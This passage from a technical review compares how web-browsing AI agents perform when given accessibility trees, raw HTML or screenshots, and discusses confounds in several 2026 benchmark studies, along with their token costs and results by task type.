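<button bid="17">Edit</button>
...
<div role="dialog" bid="41" style="position: fixed; z-index: 1000">
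  <p>Free delivery for a year</p>
  <button bid="42">Claim free delivery</button>
  <button bid="43">No thanks</button>
</div>
```

A model that interprets the style rule correctly can infer that the offer lies on top of the page and press "No thanks" before trying "Edit". The accessibility tree lists the same buttons but omits the style rule.

The team didn't test whether the advantage disappeared without the `z-index` values, and there are reasons to doubt that stacking order explains most of it. A screenshot also shows which elements cover others, but adding one to the tree raised Claude's score by only 1.2 points, compared with 14.6 for HTML. In their follow-up study, Enomoto and colleagues deleted one type of content at a time, and `style` was not among the five attributes that mattered most on WorkArena. Attributes that identify a field, such as `id` and `class`, may matter more than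 layout.

The number of rejected actions is also a poor measure of distraction. If the agent clicks "Track delivery" instead of "Edit", the browser accepts the click and the number doesn't change.

### Added information and added clutter

Changing from the tree to HTML does two things at once. It adds information that the tree lacks, and it adds a great deal of text that the task doesn't need. If the first is worth $G$ points and the second costs $C$, the experiment measures only

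$$\Delta = G - C$$

For GPT-5.1, $\Delta$ is 17.5. The removed information might have added 17.5 points while the clutter had no effect, or it might have added 25 while the clutter subtracted 7.5. In the second case, a filter that removed only the clutter would score higher than the full page. The result shows that this reduction removed something useful, but it doesn't show that clutter is harmless.

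Comparing task types roughly separates the benefit of the full page's extra information from the harm of its extra text. Catalogue orders probably need little that the tree doesn't already have, so the change there should mostly reflect the harm. Claude's score on them stayed the same and GPT-5.1 solved two more, while gpt-oss-20b solved 37 fewer, which suggests that the extra text does little harm to strong models. The results on forms suggest more harm, since GPT-5.1 lost 15 of the 50 form tasks at low reasoning and 6 at high. A model that gains overall from the full page can therefore still do worse on some tasks, though more reasoning seems to reduce the loss.

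Removing text that carries no information comes closer to measuring $C$ alone. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes rules that delete duplicate text from the accessibility tree. The rules mainly saved tokens, and their effect on success was small and varied by website. The improvement in that study came from letting the agent take 15 steps instead of 10. But an accessibility tree is already short, so this result doesn't show how much the clutter in full HTML hurts performance.

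*Region4Web* reports a small gain from a shorter tree. Its method divides the tree into regions, such as a menu or a set of search results, and a small model describes the purpose of each. The acting model chooses which regions to read in full and sees only the descriptions of the others. If something is missing, it can ask for the whole page. On WebArena, GPT-5.1 rose from 45.2% to 47.5% with 30% fewer tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 39.4% to 41.6% with 52% fewer. Each gain is about one standard error, and GPT-5.1 did worse on two of the five kinds of site. This comparison has the opposite confound, because the method adds helpful descriptions while it removes text.

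These results are consistent with the gains from HTML, because the same model, GPT-5.1, can do much better with attributes that the tree lacks and still manage without a third of the tree. Filtering HTML is a separate test. The follow-up study's trained pruning program also deleted things the agent needed, so its lower score doesn't measure the effect of clutter either. A cleaner experiment would add only the missing attributes to the tree, or delete only HTML elements that someone had checked were useless.

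### Newer models

In *Read More, Think More*, the newest models tested gained the most from HTML, but later work doesn't establish whether that advantage has kept growing, because tests of newer models mostly leave out raw HTML. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the accessibility tree, with or without a screenshot. *OS-Omni* (2026) uses only screenshots in its main tests because they are available on every platform, while accessibility trees can be incomplete or missing.

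The closest thing to a replication is *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which has 2,910 short tasks that each centre on one control, such as a date picker. GPT-5.4 passed 81.5% with a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and 90.4% with Browser Use, which also supplied information from the DOM. All six models tested both ways did better with Browser Use, by 1.8 to 9.7 points. But Browser Use also has more tools and allows up to four actions per step instead of one, so the extra page information may explain little of the gain. The gain also didn't grow steadily with the model's strength. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, gained 5.6 points, while the weaker Flash-Lite gained 9.7 but had more room to improve.

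In the same test, more input didn't always help. GPT-5.4 scored 83.8% when it had only a screenshot and clicked at coordinates, slightly better than when it also had the tree and chose elements by number. But GPT-5 mini fell from 83.1% to 48.9% without the tree. *WebPageBench* (2026), which includes the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still finds that control through screenshots works less well than control through the DOM, and that the best agent program depends on the model.

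*Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning on 100 tasks from a corrected version of WebArena. An agent that could read a page both as plain text and as an accessibility tree solved 74.0% of the tasks, while three browser agents averaged 54.7%. It often checked one version against the other, and used 74,200 input tokens per call instead of 10,200. The agents differ in other ways, including access to a search engine, so the second view of the page may explain only part of the gap.

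When the team then let the agent store pages and read selected parts with search commands, its success rate on these tasks fell. The agent could find the relevant text but often missed the controls that went with it, and used up its turns looking for them. Kim and colleagues' own system also lets the agent read selected parts, but it stores each control together with its label and related text. This system did best on all six of their benchmarks.
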